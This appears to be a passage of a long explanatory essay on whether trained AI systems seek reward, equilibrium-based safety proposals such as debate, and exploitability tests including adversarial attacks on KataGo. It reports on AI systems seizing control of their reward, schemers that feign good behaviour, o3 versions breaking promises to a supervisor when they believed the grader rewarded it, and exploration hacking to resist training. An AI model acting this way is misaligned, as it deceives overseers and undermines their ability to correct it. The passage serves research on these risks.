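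A softmax learner can do better because it makes actions with higher estimated values more likely without always choosing the highest, so it can approach an even split between two actions. In a variant where meeting Death in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5, the optimal policy is to go there two-thirds of the time. Bell and colleagues' softmax learners reliably found this policy, provided they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But the researchers also construct a problem with three actions in which such learners almost surely fail to converge. Based only on simulations, they suspect the same of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with the same policy when a win scores 1 and a loss scores −10.

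These results don't cover policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and which developers commonly use to train language models. They also don't rule out learners that evaluate whole policies instead of single actions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) explores this approach in small decision problems.

### The selection argument

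The selection argument doesn't depend on training converging. Updates strengthen whatever in the system scored well, so tendencies that score well should gradually accumulate. A system that aims for reward will score well wherever it can work out what earns reward, while a system with a narrower aim will score well only where pursuing that aim also earns reward.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, add that an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes can never find evidence against reward as the goal. If its designers send a large reward whenever something about the world satisfies them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them. It would then have a reason to take control of its reward. The argument shows that the hypothesis "reward is the goal" survives training, but other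 hypotheses may survive as well.

This problem is central to the behavioural selection model, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research proposed in 2025. The model predicts that a "cognitive pattern", a piece of internal processing that drives a system's choices, is more likely to influence the deployed system if its actions in training cause training to keep it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes three families of patterns that are about equally good at getting themselves kept. Fitness-seekers want to be kept, or want something closely tied to it, such as reward. Schemers want something else in the long run and seek to be kept as a means to it. Kludges are bundles of narrower drives that happen to produce the same behaviour together.

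Fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges behave roughly the same during training, so we can't use their scores to tell which one training will produce. Redwood Research suggests that simplicity might help. A single goal that applies everywhere is reinforced everywhere, which counts against kludges. Schemers also have a single goal, but they need an extra step of reasoning about why to score well, and that step may weaken if training never uses it. This favours fitness-seekers, though the post calls their emergence "far from certain". It also says reward isn't special among the things a fitness-seeker might want. A system that wants above all to influence the deployed model would give up reward to do so, and so might be fitter than a reward-seeker.

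*Physics of RL* (2026) turns part of this into a toy model. Suppose a system reasons about reward in a fraction p of its attempts at a task. These attempts earn S on average and the others earn L, so the expected reward is

J = pS + (1 − p)L

Gradient ascent on J changes the log-odds of p at a rate proportional to p(1 − p)(S − L). If S is greater than L, reward-seeking spreads, but slowly at first. For the same gap between S and L, the rate when p is 1% is about a twenty-fifth of the rate when p is 50%. Meanwhile, the system gets better at the task by other means, so L rises, and the gap may close before reward-seeking becomes common. Training on many environments makes reward-seeking more likely to become common if reasoning about reward carries over between environments and task-specific skills don't. The rarer such reasoning is at the start, the more environments this takes. The author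 calls several of the assumptions unrealistic and proposes experiments to check them.

### Turner's denial

Turner rejects inferring a system's aims from what training selects. He later added a note to Stavrianos's post, which extends POWER to several agents. In it, he objects that the post treats reward functions as "specifying goals", which he considers a damaging misconception. He writes that in many cases a reward signal is "akin to a per-datapoint learning rate".

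The comparison is easiest to see in policy-gradient methods. In the simplest version, after an agent has taken action a in state s and collected a return G, the training program changes the policy's parameters θ by

Δθ = α × G × ∇ log π(a | s)

The gradient is the direction that makes the action more likely, and G determines how far to move that way, or the opposite way if G is negative. The formula doesn't require the policy to represent reward, let alone pursue it. If a chess program wins after sacrificing a knight, the update strengthens whatever computation led to the sacrifice, such as a habit of attacking exposed kings. It strengthens reasoning about reward only if that reasoning helped to choose the move.

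On this view, training that selects for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If a chess program earns reward only by giving checkmate, training favours wanting checkmate as strongly as wanting reward. The usual precedent is evolution, which selected for leaving descendants, even though descendants are not the main thing people want.

*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer gwern's reply that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. AlphaZero, which learned by self-play, is a plausible example. It chooses each move by searching possible continuations for those most likely to end in a win, so its designers built the aim into the search. But the search relies on a trained network to judge positions, and Turner's claim that reward is not the target may still hold for that network.

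Language models raise a different difficulty because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so updates can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner has since accepted this point and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did before, though he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning makes a language model more responsive to what it believes earns reward. They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents claimed that the automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's claimed the reverse. They then gave each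 copy a coding task it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the belief grew from 16 percentage points to 78, which is hard to reconcile with a confident prediction that reinforcement learning won't produce reward-seeking. But the strength of the trend varied between tasks, and the method can't show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The experiment also involves a grader, which doesn't learn to beat the model as an opponent would.

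### Scoring higher against current opponents

When opponents learn too, the selection argument supports only the weaker claim that updates favour whatever scored higher against the current opponents. Such updates needn't increase anyone's reward over time. If two copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma start out cooperating, each step towards defection scores better against the current copy but lowers the average return of both. With the payoffs used earlier, each copy's return falls from −1 to −3, even though every update favoured the action with the higher reward.

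Training may even select against a system that wants reward. If the system knows it is playing a copy of itself, it has a reason to cooperate, because the copy will probably reason the same way. But whenever one copy happens to defect against a cooperator, it earns 0 instead of −1, and the update makes defection more likely. Training then favours a system that seeks the best return on each action, taking the other player's behaviour as given, over one that seeks the most reward from its policy as a whole.

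Changing opponents may, however, give reward-seekers an advantage over kludges. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the original proposal, states that all the fittest patterns lead to the same behaviour in training, and a footnote adds that this assumes a unique optimum. If the best behaviour keeps changing, a habit of playing heads earns reward only until opponents respond, while a system that works out what will be rewarded can switch at once. This difference should matter most when the policy meets many different opponents between updates, because the updates can't tune a habit to each one. Many environments have a similar effect in *Physics of RL*, but that model contains no opponents. A system that simply wants to win would have the same advantage as a reward-seeker.

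Turner's denial is about what an update does to a network. It doesn't assume that training approaches an optimum, so the absence of one neither supports nor refutes it. The denial does affect what the theorem about POWER implies for trained systems. In a two-player constant-sum game, the players' rewards are exactly opposed, but their aims may not be if they have learned to pursue something other than reward. Two chess programs that had both learned to prolong games could both achieve that aim, although only one could win. The inequality that Stavrianos proves would still hold for their rewards, but their power to achieve their learned aims needn't be scarce.

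## The case for predicting from equilibria

The convergence theorem for Q-learning assumes a fixed environment, but some guarantees about learning hold however a learner's opponents change. They limit how much better the learner could have done, in hindsight, by playing one policy throughout. When both learners in a two-player zero-sum game have this guarantee, their average play approaches a Nash equilibrium, and all equilibria give a player the same expected payoff. Someone who knows the rules of the game can therefore predict how well the learners will do on average without knowing how they work inside or what they want. Several proposals for aligning AI systems rely on such predictions.

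### Equilibria that fit together

Let u(x, y) be the first player's payoff when the players follow policies x and y, so that the second player gets −u(x, y). Suppose that (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria. Then

u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y) ≥ u(x′, y′) ≥ u(x, y′) ≥ u(x, y)

The first step holds because x is a best response to y, and the second because y′ is a best response to x′ and so keeps u as low as possible. The other two steps work the same way. The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all four payoffs are equal. Both equilibria therefore have the same value, and x is also in equilibrium with y′. This means that two players who have learned different equilibria are still in equilibrium when they play each other, whereas players who have learned different conventions in the coordination game earn nothing.

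Equilibria with the same value can involve different behaviour. Suppose the first player can stop, which gives both players 0, or continue, which lets the second player choose whether to win 1 or 5 from the first. The first player does best to stop in either case, so the second player never has to choose, and planning to take 1 is as consistent with equilibrium as planning to take 5. But if an unfamiliar opponent continues by mistake, the first policy wins 1 and the second wins 5. Stricter solution concepts require the best choice after every possible move. A learner can do well in training without meeting that standard, because playing badly in positions it never reaches doesn't lower its training score.

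### From low regret to equilibrium

A player's regret after T rounds is what the best single policy would have earned against the opponent's actual play, minus what the player did earn. If xₜ and yₜ are the policies in round t, the two regrets are

R₁ = maxₓ Σₜ u(x, yₜ) − Σₜ u(xₜ, yₜ)

R₂ = Σₜ u(xₜ, yₜ) − min_y Σₜ u(xₜ, y)

The second line has a minimum because the second player wants u to be low. Let x̄ and ȳ be the average policies, which means that each player picks one of its T policies at random before a game and follows it to the end. The average payoff of x against y₁, …, y_T is then u(x, ȳ), and the same goes for the other player. In the sum of the two regrets, the payoffs that the players actually received cancel. Dividing by T leaves

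maxₓ u(x, ȳ) − min_y u(x̄, y) = (R₁ + R₂)/T

Since u(x̄, ȳ) lies between the two terms on the left, neither player can gain more than (R₁ + R₂)/T by deviating from its average policy. If both average regrets shrink to zero, the average policies approach an equilibrium.

Simple learning rules achieve this. After every round, one such rule multiplies each action's probability by a factor that grows with what the action earned or would have earned, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With suitable step sizes, the bound on its average regret after T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√T whatever the opponent does, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

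The theorem is about average policies, and the individual policies can be quite different. In the four-step cycle of best responses in matching pennies, each player wins twice and loses twice. A player who had always chosen heads or always chosen tails would also have broken even, so neither player has any regret. Their average policies choose heads and tails with equal probability, as in the equilibrium, but every policy in the cycle is as exploitable as a policy in this game can be. Developers usually deploy the latest policy, which the theorem doesn't cover unless that policy also converges.

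This approach has succeeded in poker. The game has too many policies to list, so counterfactual regret minimisation, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, keeps a separate regret for each situation that a player can recognise from its own cards and the betting so far. These local regrets limit the regret of the whole policy. In 2015, Michael Bowling's group at the University of Alberta used a variant to solve two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes so closely that a lifetime of play wouldn't reveal the remaining error. Two years later, Libratus, a Carnegie Mellon University program that also used counterfactual regret minimisation, beat four leading professionals at two-player Texas hold'em without fixed bet sizes. The designers knew in advance what the learning rule should approach, without having to assume that the program wanted to win.

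### Three players, or payoffs that don't cancel

The proof requires the two players' payoffs to sum to zero, which they don't in a general-sum game. It also fails for three players, even if their payoffs sum to zero, because any two-player general-sum game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a bystander who makes no choices and whose payoff offsets the other two players' total.

What low regret still guarantees is a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over joint actions such that, for every player i and every fixed action b,

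E[uᵢ(a)] ≥ E[uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ)]

where a is a joint action drawn from the distribution. We can picture a mediator who draws a joint action and privately tells each player its part. The condition means that no player would gain by deciding in advance to ignore the mediator and always play b. Learners have no mediator, but the record of their play can stand in for one. If we take the share of rounds in which each joint action occurred, a player's average regret is exactly the most it could gain by such a decision.

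A correlated equilibrium meets a stricter condition, that no player would gain by disobeying even after hearing its part. Traffic lights are the usual example, since a driver who sees green and knows the cross traffic sees red has no reason to stop.

Both conditions allow much more than a Nash equilibrium does. Suppose the two players in the Stag Hunt alternate between both hunting stag and both hunting hare, for an average of 3 each. Against the same sequence of moves by the partner, always hunting stag would have averaged 2 and always hunting hare 2.5, so neither player has any regret. But each player's average policy is to hunt stag half the time, and hare is the better choice against a partner who does that independently, so the average policies are not a Nash equilibrium.

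Low regret doesn't even rule out actions that are bad against every opponent. In the driving version of the coordination game, give each agent a third option, following convention A wastefully, which always earns it 1 less than following A normally. Suppose the agents alternate between both following B, for 10 each, and both following A wastefully, for 9 each. They average 9.5, while any fixed action would match the partner only half the time and earn at most 5 on average. Neither agent has any regret, although both choose the wasteful option in half of all rounds. A correlated equilibrium excludes this behavior. Some learning rules reach correlated equilibria by also ensuring that the learner couldn't have gained by replacing one action with another every time it played the first.

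Programs that minimise regret can still play well in such games. In 2019, Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker, although no theorem guaranteed that its learning would reach an equilibrium. With six players, an equilibrium policy doesn't protect a player from losing if several of the others change their play. An observer could have correctly predicted that Pluribus would play well, but the prediction would have rested on experience with similar programs rather than on a theorem.

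### Preferences that form a cycle

Some researchers have turned alignment problems into two-player zero-sum games because the guarantees are so much stronger there. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) does this for training language models on human preferences. The usual method first fits a reward model that scores each answer, then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Scores always put answers in order from best to worst, but a group's preferences may have no such order, even if each member's preferences do. In an example from the paper, three annotators rank three answers as follows.

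| Annotator | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Z | X | Y |
| Second | Y | Z | X |
| Third | X | Y | Z |

Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Whichever answer a model gives, two-thirds of the annotators prefer a specific alternative.

Munos and colleagues instead use a preference model, which estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one answer to another. Two policies answer the same prompt, and each policy's payoff is the probability that a person prefers its answer. These payoffs always add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum and the earlier results apply. With the three annotators, the only equilibrium policy gives each of the three answers a third of the time. It wins half of all comparisons whatever the other policy does.

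The two methods differ more clearly when one group is slightly larger. Suppose 36% of people rank the answers as the third annotator does, and 32% agree with each of the others. X now does best on average, so a reward model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison scores it highest. A policy that maximises that score always gives X, although 64% of people prefer Z to X. If the second annotator's group has the 36% instead, the policy switches to always giving Y. The equilibrium policy changes much less. In the first case, it gives X and Z 36% of the time each and Y 28% of the time.

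Munos and colleagues see this as better alignment with the diversity of human preferences. Their claim is reasonable when preferences form a cycle. But if one answer beats every other by 51% to 49%, the equilibrium policy always gives that answer, even though 49% prefer the other answer in each comparison.

In practice, the method also penalises a policy for moving away from a reference policy, which gives the game exactly one equilibrium. Munos and colleagues prove that the latest policy of their algorithm converges to it, so developers don't have to store an average of many large models. The proof assumes that the probability of each answer can be adjusted separately, which isn't true of any language model. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies a more realistic setting and proves convergence for a simple form of self-play, but it also identifies a possible instability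 and presents a modified algorithm intended to remove it.

Munos and colleagues also trained models to summarise text against an opponent that blended the current policy with the initial one. When the blend was close to the current policy, a judge model preferred the trained policy's summaries to those from pure self-play in 59% of comparisons. They say this shows that the method can work in practice, but doesn't establish which method is better.

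### Honesty as an equilibrium

In the preference game, people can compare the answers themselves. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) applies equilibrium reasoning to questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI debaters each state an answer and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The debaters compete to win, so the game is zero-sum. The paper's central claim is that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If this is true, Irving and colleagues hope that both debaters try to tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium. They also hope that training can find such an equilibrium and remain stable near it.

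One option is to reward both debaters when both seem honest, but then the game would no longer be zero-sum. Since nobody can define honesty in advance, the debaters could collude by telling lies that are consistent with each other.

The theoretical support for debate is a theorem about optimal play. With a judge limited to quick computations, optimal debaters can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. For example, suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a billion. She must also state how many lie in the lower half of that range, which fixes her claim about the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of these claims must be wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 30 rounds, the debaters disagree about a single number, and the judge checks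 whether it is prime. So Alice can't win with a false total if Bob always knows which half is wrong.

Irving and colleagues' experiment also examined near-optimal play. The debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit, while the judge, a simple image classifier, saw only the six pixels they chose to reveal. One debater had to argue for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels, while the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. The debaters chose their pixels by searching through possible moves, without training, so the result supports the claim that honesty wins in this game but doesn't test whether training would find the honest strategy.

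Irving and colleagues describe one way training could go wrong. Once both debaters become honest, they have no lies to refute, so, as in the stop-or-continue game, there is little pressure to keep the skill of refuting them. The debaters lose that skill, and then one goes back to lying and wins for a while. Training against a pool of earlier debaters sometimes helps, but Irving and colleagues note that it isn't guaranteed to.

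### Arguments that neither side can check

Real debaters also have limited computing power. Suppose Alice claims that the product of two large primes is itself prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob can quickly test the number and learn that it isn't prime, but to win he has to say which range contains a factor, and no one knows a fast way to find out. In an obfuscated argument like this one, both debaters know that there is a flaw, but neither can find it. The theorem still holds, because an optimal Bob would find the factor, but it doesn't describe any debater that developers could train.

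One solution is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people can check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side needs only a moderate amount of computation, even if the dishonest side uses vastly more. But complete arguments can be very long. To keep debates short, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the debaters different roles. Alice, the prover, answers the question and supports her answer with a few subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how probable each claim is.

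In each round, Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and then breaks the claim into subclaims. Bob estimates the probability of each subclaim. When these estimates imply a different probability for the current claim from the one he gave before, Alice wins an amount that depends on the size of the gap if she named the right direction, and loses that amount if she named the wrong one. She then chooses a subclaim for the next round. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

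This removes the advantage of obfuscation. Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob can be certain that one is false and still give each of them a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, and Bob's estimate for it is off by only ten percentage points. She can't do much better, because she doesn't know which one is false either.

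The drawback is that Bob can also cast doubt on a true conclusion by expressing slight doubt about many subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is misjudged with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the argument that most studies find this has ρ = 4. An argument that fails if any of its ten steps fails has ρ = 10. If Alice can't find a stable argument for a true answer, the protocol rejects the answer. This makes the protocol less useful but not less safe.

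The main result is about a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, here Alice, commits to a policy and the other then chooses a best response. If Alice can answer all the subclaims correctly and her arguments are stable, apart from rare exceptions, then in every approximate equilibrium of this kind she gives the correct answer with probability above 1 − 5ε.

The theorem allows only a very close approximation to equilibrium. Each player's possible gain from changing policy must be less than ε/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of subclaims. With ρ = 4, five levels and ε = 0.01, the theorem guarantees that more than 95% of answers are correct only if the possible gain is below about 0.0000024, in a game whose last round is worth up to 1. Exceptions to the assumptions about Alice's arguments must be just as rare.

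The proof builds Bob's estimates step by step with a low-regret rule, and the regret bound limits how many steps are needed. But each step uses the true answers, which nobody has, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the procedure "cannot be run". The proof therefore shows that a good enough Bob exists, but not that training can find him. The bound on the size of Bob's computation also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in a round. With ten subclaims this factor is about a billion, so the result is mainly useful when q is small.

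The July 2026 version of the main theorem corrects an earlier error in the definition of stability. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) addresses the larger gap and argues that theories of how people can supervise stronger AI systems should centre on learning.

### What a safety case has to assume about training

A developer who wanted to rely on debate would have to close this gap. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, all at the UK AI Security Institute, set out what that would take. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The developer would have to defend four claims:

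1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low after deployment.
4. With an error rate that low, the system can't cause unacceptable harm.

Buhl and colleagues use "honesty" to mean only that the system gives correct answers, and they don't try to show that it has good aims. They assume that every remaining error does as much damage as possible, and limit the argument to settings where serious harm would take many errors. Predicting from equilibria is appealing because nobody has to find out what the system wants, but this argument doesn't cover settings where a few errors could be disastrous. An equilibrium of the debate game also doesn't limit what the system does outside that game, so the argument needs the third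 claim, and the sketch subjects the agent's answers and actions in deployment to further debates.

The second claim depends on the judge as well as the game, and experiments on judges in 2026 have had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with language models as judges, all concerning ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate helped people correct their judgements, but in most settings weaker models had no comparable gain, and in some their accuracy fell. This matters for the sketch because it uses a model to simulate human judges, although a model trained for that purpose might do better. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title using debates that keep the evidence and conclusions fixed while varying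 how the debaters connect them.

Some evidence from training is also encouraging. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that when another AI model supplied the feedback, debate reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what its developers intended. The paper leaves for future work the tasks that cannot be checked automatically, where debate would be most valuable.

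The first claim depends most on learning. Buhl and colleagues divide it into three parts. First, a pair of debaters with realistic computing power must be able to reach an approximate equilibrium, which a proof could show. Second, training must have settled, which developers can partly check by seeing whether further training still improves the debaters. Third, it must have settled close to a global equilibrium, so that neither debater could do much better even with a very different policy. They have only weak evidence for this third part. Efficient methods exist for games small enough to write out as a table, but debate between language models is too large for that.

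Buhl and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn high reward, so that training won't reinforce it. Predicting from equilibria was attractive because the prediction didn't depend on what the system wanted, but a system that wants to protect its current aims has a reason to stop training from reaching the equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues would need evidence that the debaters aren't passing up much reward in this way, and they acknowledge that they don't know how to get it. They conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

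Even with such evidence, an argument about where training ends doesn't cover the policies along the way. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique based on established safety engineering practice, objects more generally that work on alignment safety cases rarely considers harms over a system's whole life.

Buhl and colleagues suggest that one way to detect exploration hacking is to freeze Alice's policy and keep training Bob against it. If Alice's reward hardly falls, this is some evidence that she wasn't holding back. Nobody needs to know the equilibrium to run this test. But if both debaters are copies of the same model, Bob may have the same reasons as Alice to leave some arguments untried, and her reward could stay high even though a better opponent would beat her.

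## The case for measuring exploitability instead

Buhl and colleagues' test with a frozen debater doesn't require training to have converged. It estimates the debater's exploitability, which is the most an opponent could win from it beyond the value of the game. Every policy in a two-player zero-sum game has an exploitability, whether it was trained briefly, trained fully, or written by hand. Researchers can therefore estimate how badly an opponent could beat a particular policy without knowing whether training was approaching an equilibrium. This is useful because guarantees about average play don't cover the latest policy.

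### A number for every policy

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The game is symmetric, so its value is 0. One player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who knows this can calculate the average score of each reply.

| Opponent's reply | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
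| Rock | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Paper | 0.5 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| Scissors | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.25 |

Paper is the best response, so the policy has an exploitability of 0.25. More generally, if the player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, the opponent earns s − p with rock, r − s with paper and p − r with scissors. These three amounts add to zero, so at least one is positive unless all are zero. Exploitability is the largest of the three, and it is zero only when r, p and s are each a third. A player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1, the maximum.

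A policy can look much safer than it is when tested against an equilibrium policy, because an equilibrium policy may win little from weak opponents. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained an agent for 100,000 games of Leduc poker, a miniature version of poker, and then played it against a near-equilibrium policy. The agent lost about 0.72 a game. Against a best response, it would have lost about 2.39 a game, slightly more than a player who acts at random would lose to its own best response.

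### What the players' POWER adds up to

Best-response gains also explain the gap in Stavrianos's theorem between the players' summed POWER in a constant-sum game and the constant c. If Uᵢ(σ) is again the reward that player i actually expects, and Gᵢ(σ) is what player i would gain by switching to a best response, then

POWERᵢ(σ) = Uᵢ(σ) + Gᵢ(σ)

The rewards Uᵢ(σ) add up to c, so summing over all players gives

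Σᵢ POWERᵢ(σ) = c + Σᵢ Gᵢ(σ)

This identity follows algebraically from the published definitions and needs no assumptions beyond the theorem's. It makes precise Stavrianos's intuition that lost reward is "double-counted". When one player makes a mistake, that player still has the power to do better, and the opponent has the power to profit from the mistake.

With two players, the most the first player can get against σ₂ is their value of the game plus the exploitability of σ₂. A player's POWER is therefore high exactly when the opponent is easy to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, if one player chooses rock half the time and the other plays all three moves equally often, the first has a POWER of 0 and the second a POWER of 0.25. With three or more players, the identity still holds, but the total no longer splits into a separate exploitability for each player, because what each can gain depends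 on what all the others do together.

### Attackers that have to learn

Computing exploitability exactly means finding a best response, and a program can only be sure it has found one by working through every situation that could arise. Timbers and colleagues call this barely feasible for two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points, compared with about 10¹⁷⁰ for Go.

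Exact exploitability, where it can be calculated, can settle disputes about training methods. Researchers had developed specialised algorithms for games with hidden information because they believed simple self-play fails in them. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, computed exact exploitability in five large games across 7,000 training runs. The specialised algorithms, including some based on counterfactual regret minimisation, did no better than general-purpose policy-gradient methods. In still larger games, head-to-head play remains the standard measure, according to *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

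The alternative is to freeze the policy and train an attacker against it. The attacker rarely finds a best response, but a best response would win at least as much as the attacker does, so the attacker's winnings are a lower bound on exploitability.

How close the bound comes to the true exploitability depends on the attacker. Timbers and colleagues tested their attacker on a version of Texas hold'em with only a few bet sizes, against simple policies whose exploitability they could calculate. The attacker found 99% of the exploitability of a player who acts at random, but only 69% for a player who always calls. A hand-written poker heuristic found 65% for the random player and 99% for the caller.

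An attack can also fail completely against a beatable policy. Timbers and colleagues trained their own version of AlphaZero on chess and attacked it at several stages. The attacker learned to exploit the program as it stood after 50,000 training steps, but not after 100,000 or more. The program was still beatable at that point, since it couldn't beat the chess engine Stockfish at any setting above level 5. Timbers and colleagues think the attacker never happened to win a game, so it had nothing to learn from.

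They also point out that exploitability is a crude measure in games like chess. A strong program that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because a best response always beats both. They suggest also measuring how much training an attacker needs.

### The attack on KataGo

The best-known test of this kind uses Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) expected KataGo to be unusually hard to exploit, because it plays far better than any human and self-play should already have removed the easy exploits.

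Wang and colleagues call their method victim-play. The attacker starts from a random network, plays against a frozen copy of KataGo, and learns only from its own moves. When it looks ahead, it predicts KataGo's replies using KataGo's network instead of its own network, which ordinary self-play would use. It can query KataGo's network but has no access to the weights. To give the attacker something to learn from early on, they first matched it with old versions of KataGo, then with newer ones, and then let KataGo search more before each move.

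The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the scoring rules for computer Go favoured the attacker. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all its next 1,000 games.

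They then trained a new attacker against the patched program, and it wins in a quite different way. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. Training this attacker took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo. The attacker also beats the unpatched KataGo. In the table, visits are the positions that KataGo examines before each move.

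| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, one move takes over an hour on good consumer hardware. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the players split the colours evenly, the value of the game is 0.5. An opponent's win rate of 97.3% then implies an exploitability of at least about 0.47, out of a possible 0.5.

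The attacker is not a good Go player. It beats KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and human amateurs beat the attacker. Earlier work had argued that games like Go become more transitive as players improve, which would make a cycle at this level unlikely. KataGo was very strong against the opponents it trained with but had a large weakness against an opponent unlike any of them.

Humans can also exploit this weakness, and other Go programs share it. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, learned the strategy from the attacker's games and, playing by hand, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional given that advantage would almost never lose. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two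 other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the attacker loses to human amateurs, and a player that weak would normally win no games against either program. Other people have since used the strategy by hand to beat both programs, as well as FineArt and Sai.

Self-play may have left the weakness in place because a simple rule for counting the empty points next to a group would give the right answer in more than 99.9% of cases, so training does little to replace it with a more complicated one. This explanation comes from a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, an online post about the attack, and the commenter is more than 70% confident that it is roughly right.

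### Three defences

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of self-play games from positions with such rings already on the board. The original attacker won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of its games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues followed this up in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) by testing three defences. They wanted a program that avoids blunders no human would make, takes a lot of compute to attack, and can overcome its weaknesses by searching more. The first defence was the one KataGo's developer had chosen, now with more than twice as much training. In the second, a defender learned to beat the latest attacker and a new attacker then learned to beat the defender, for nine rounds. For the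 third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained this program from scratch by self-play to the level of top humans.

Newly trained attackers beat all three. The table includes a figure from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI.

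| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, last attacker of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
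| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

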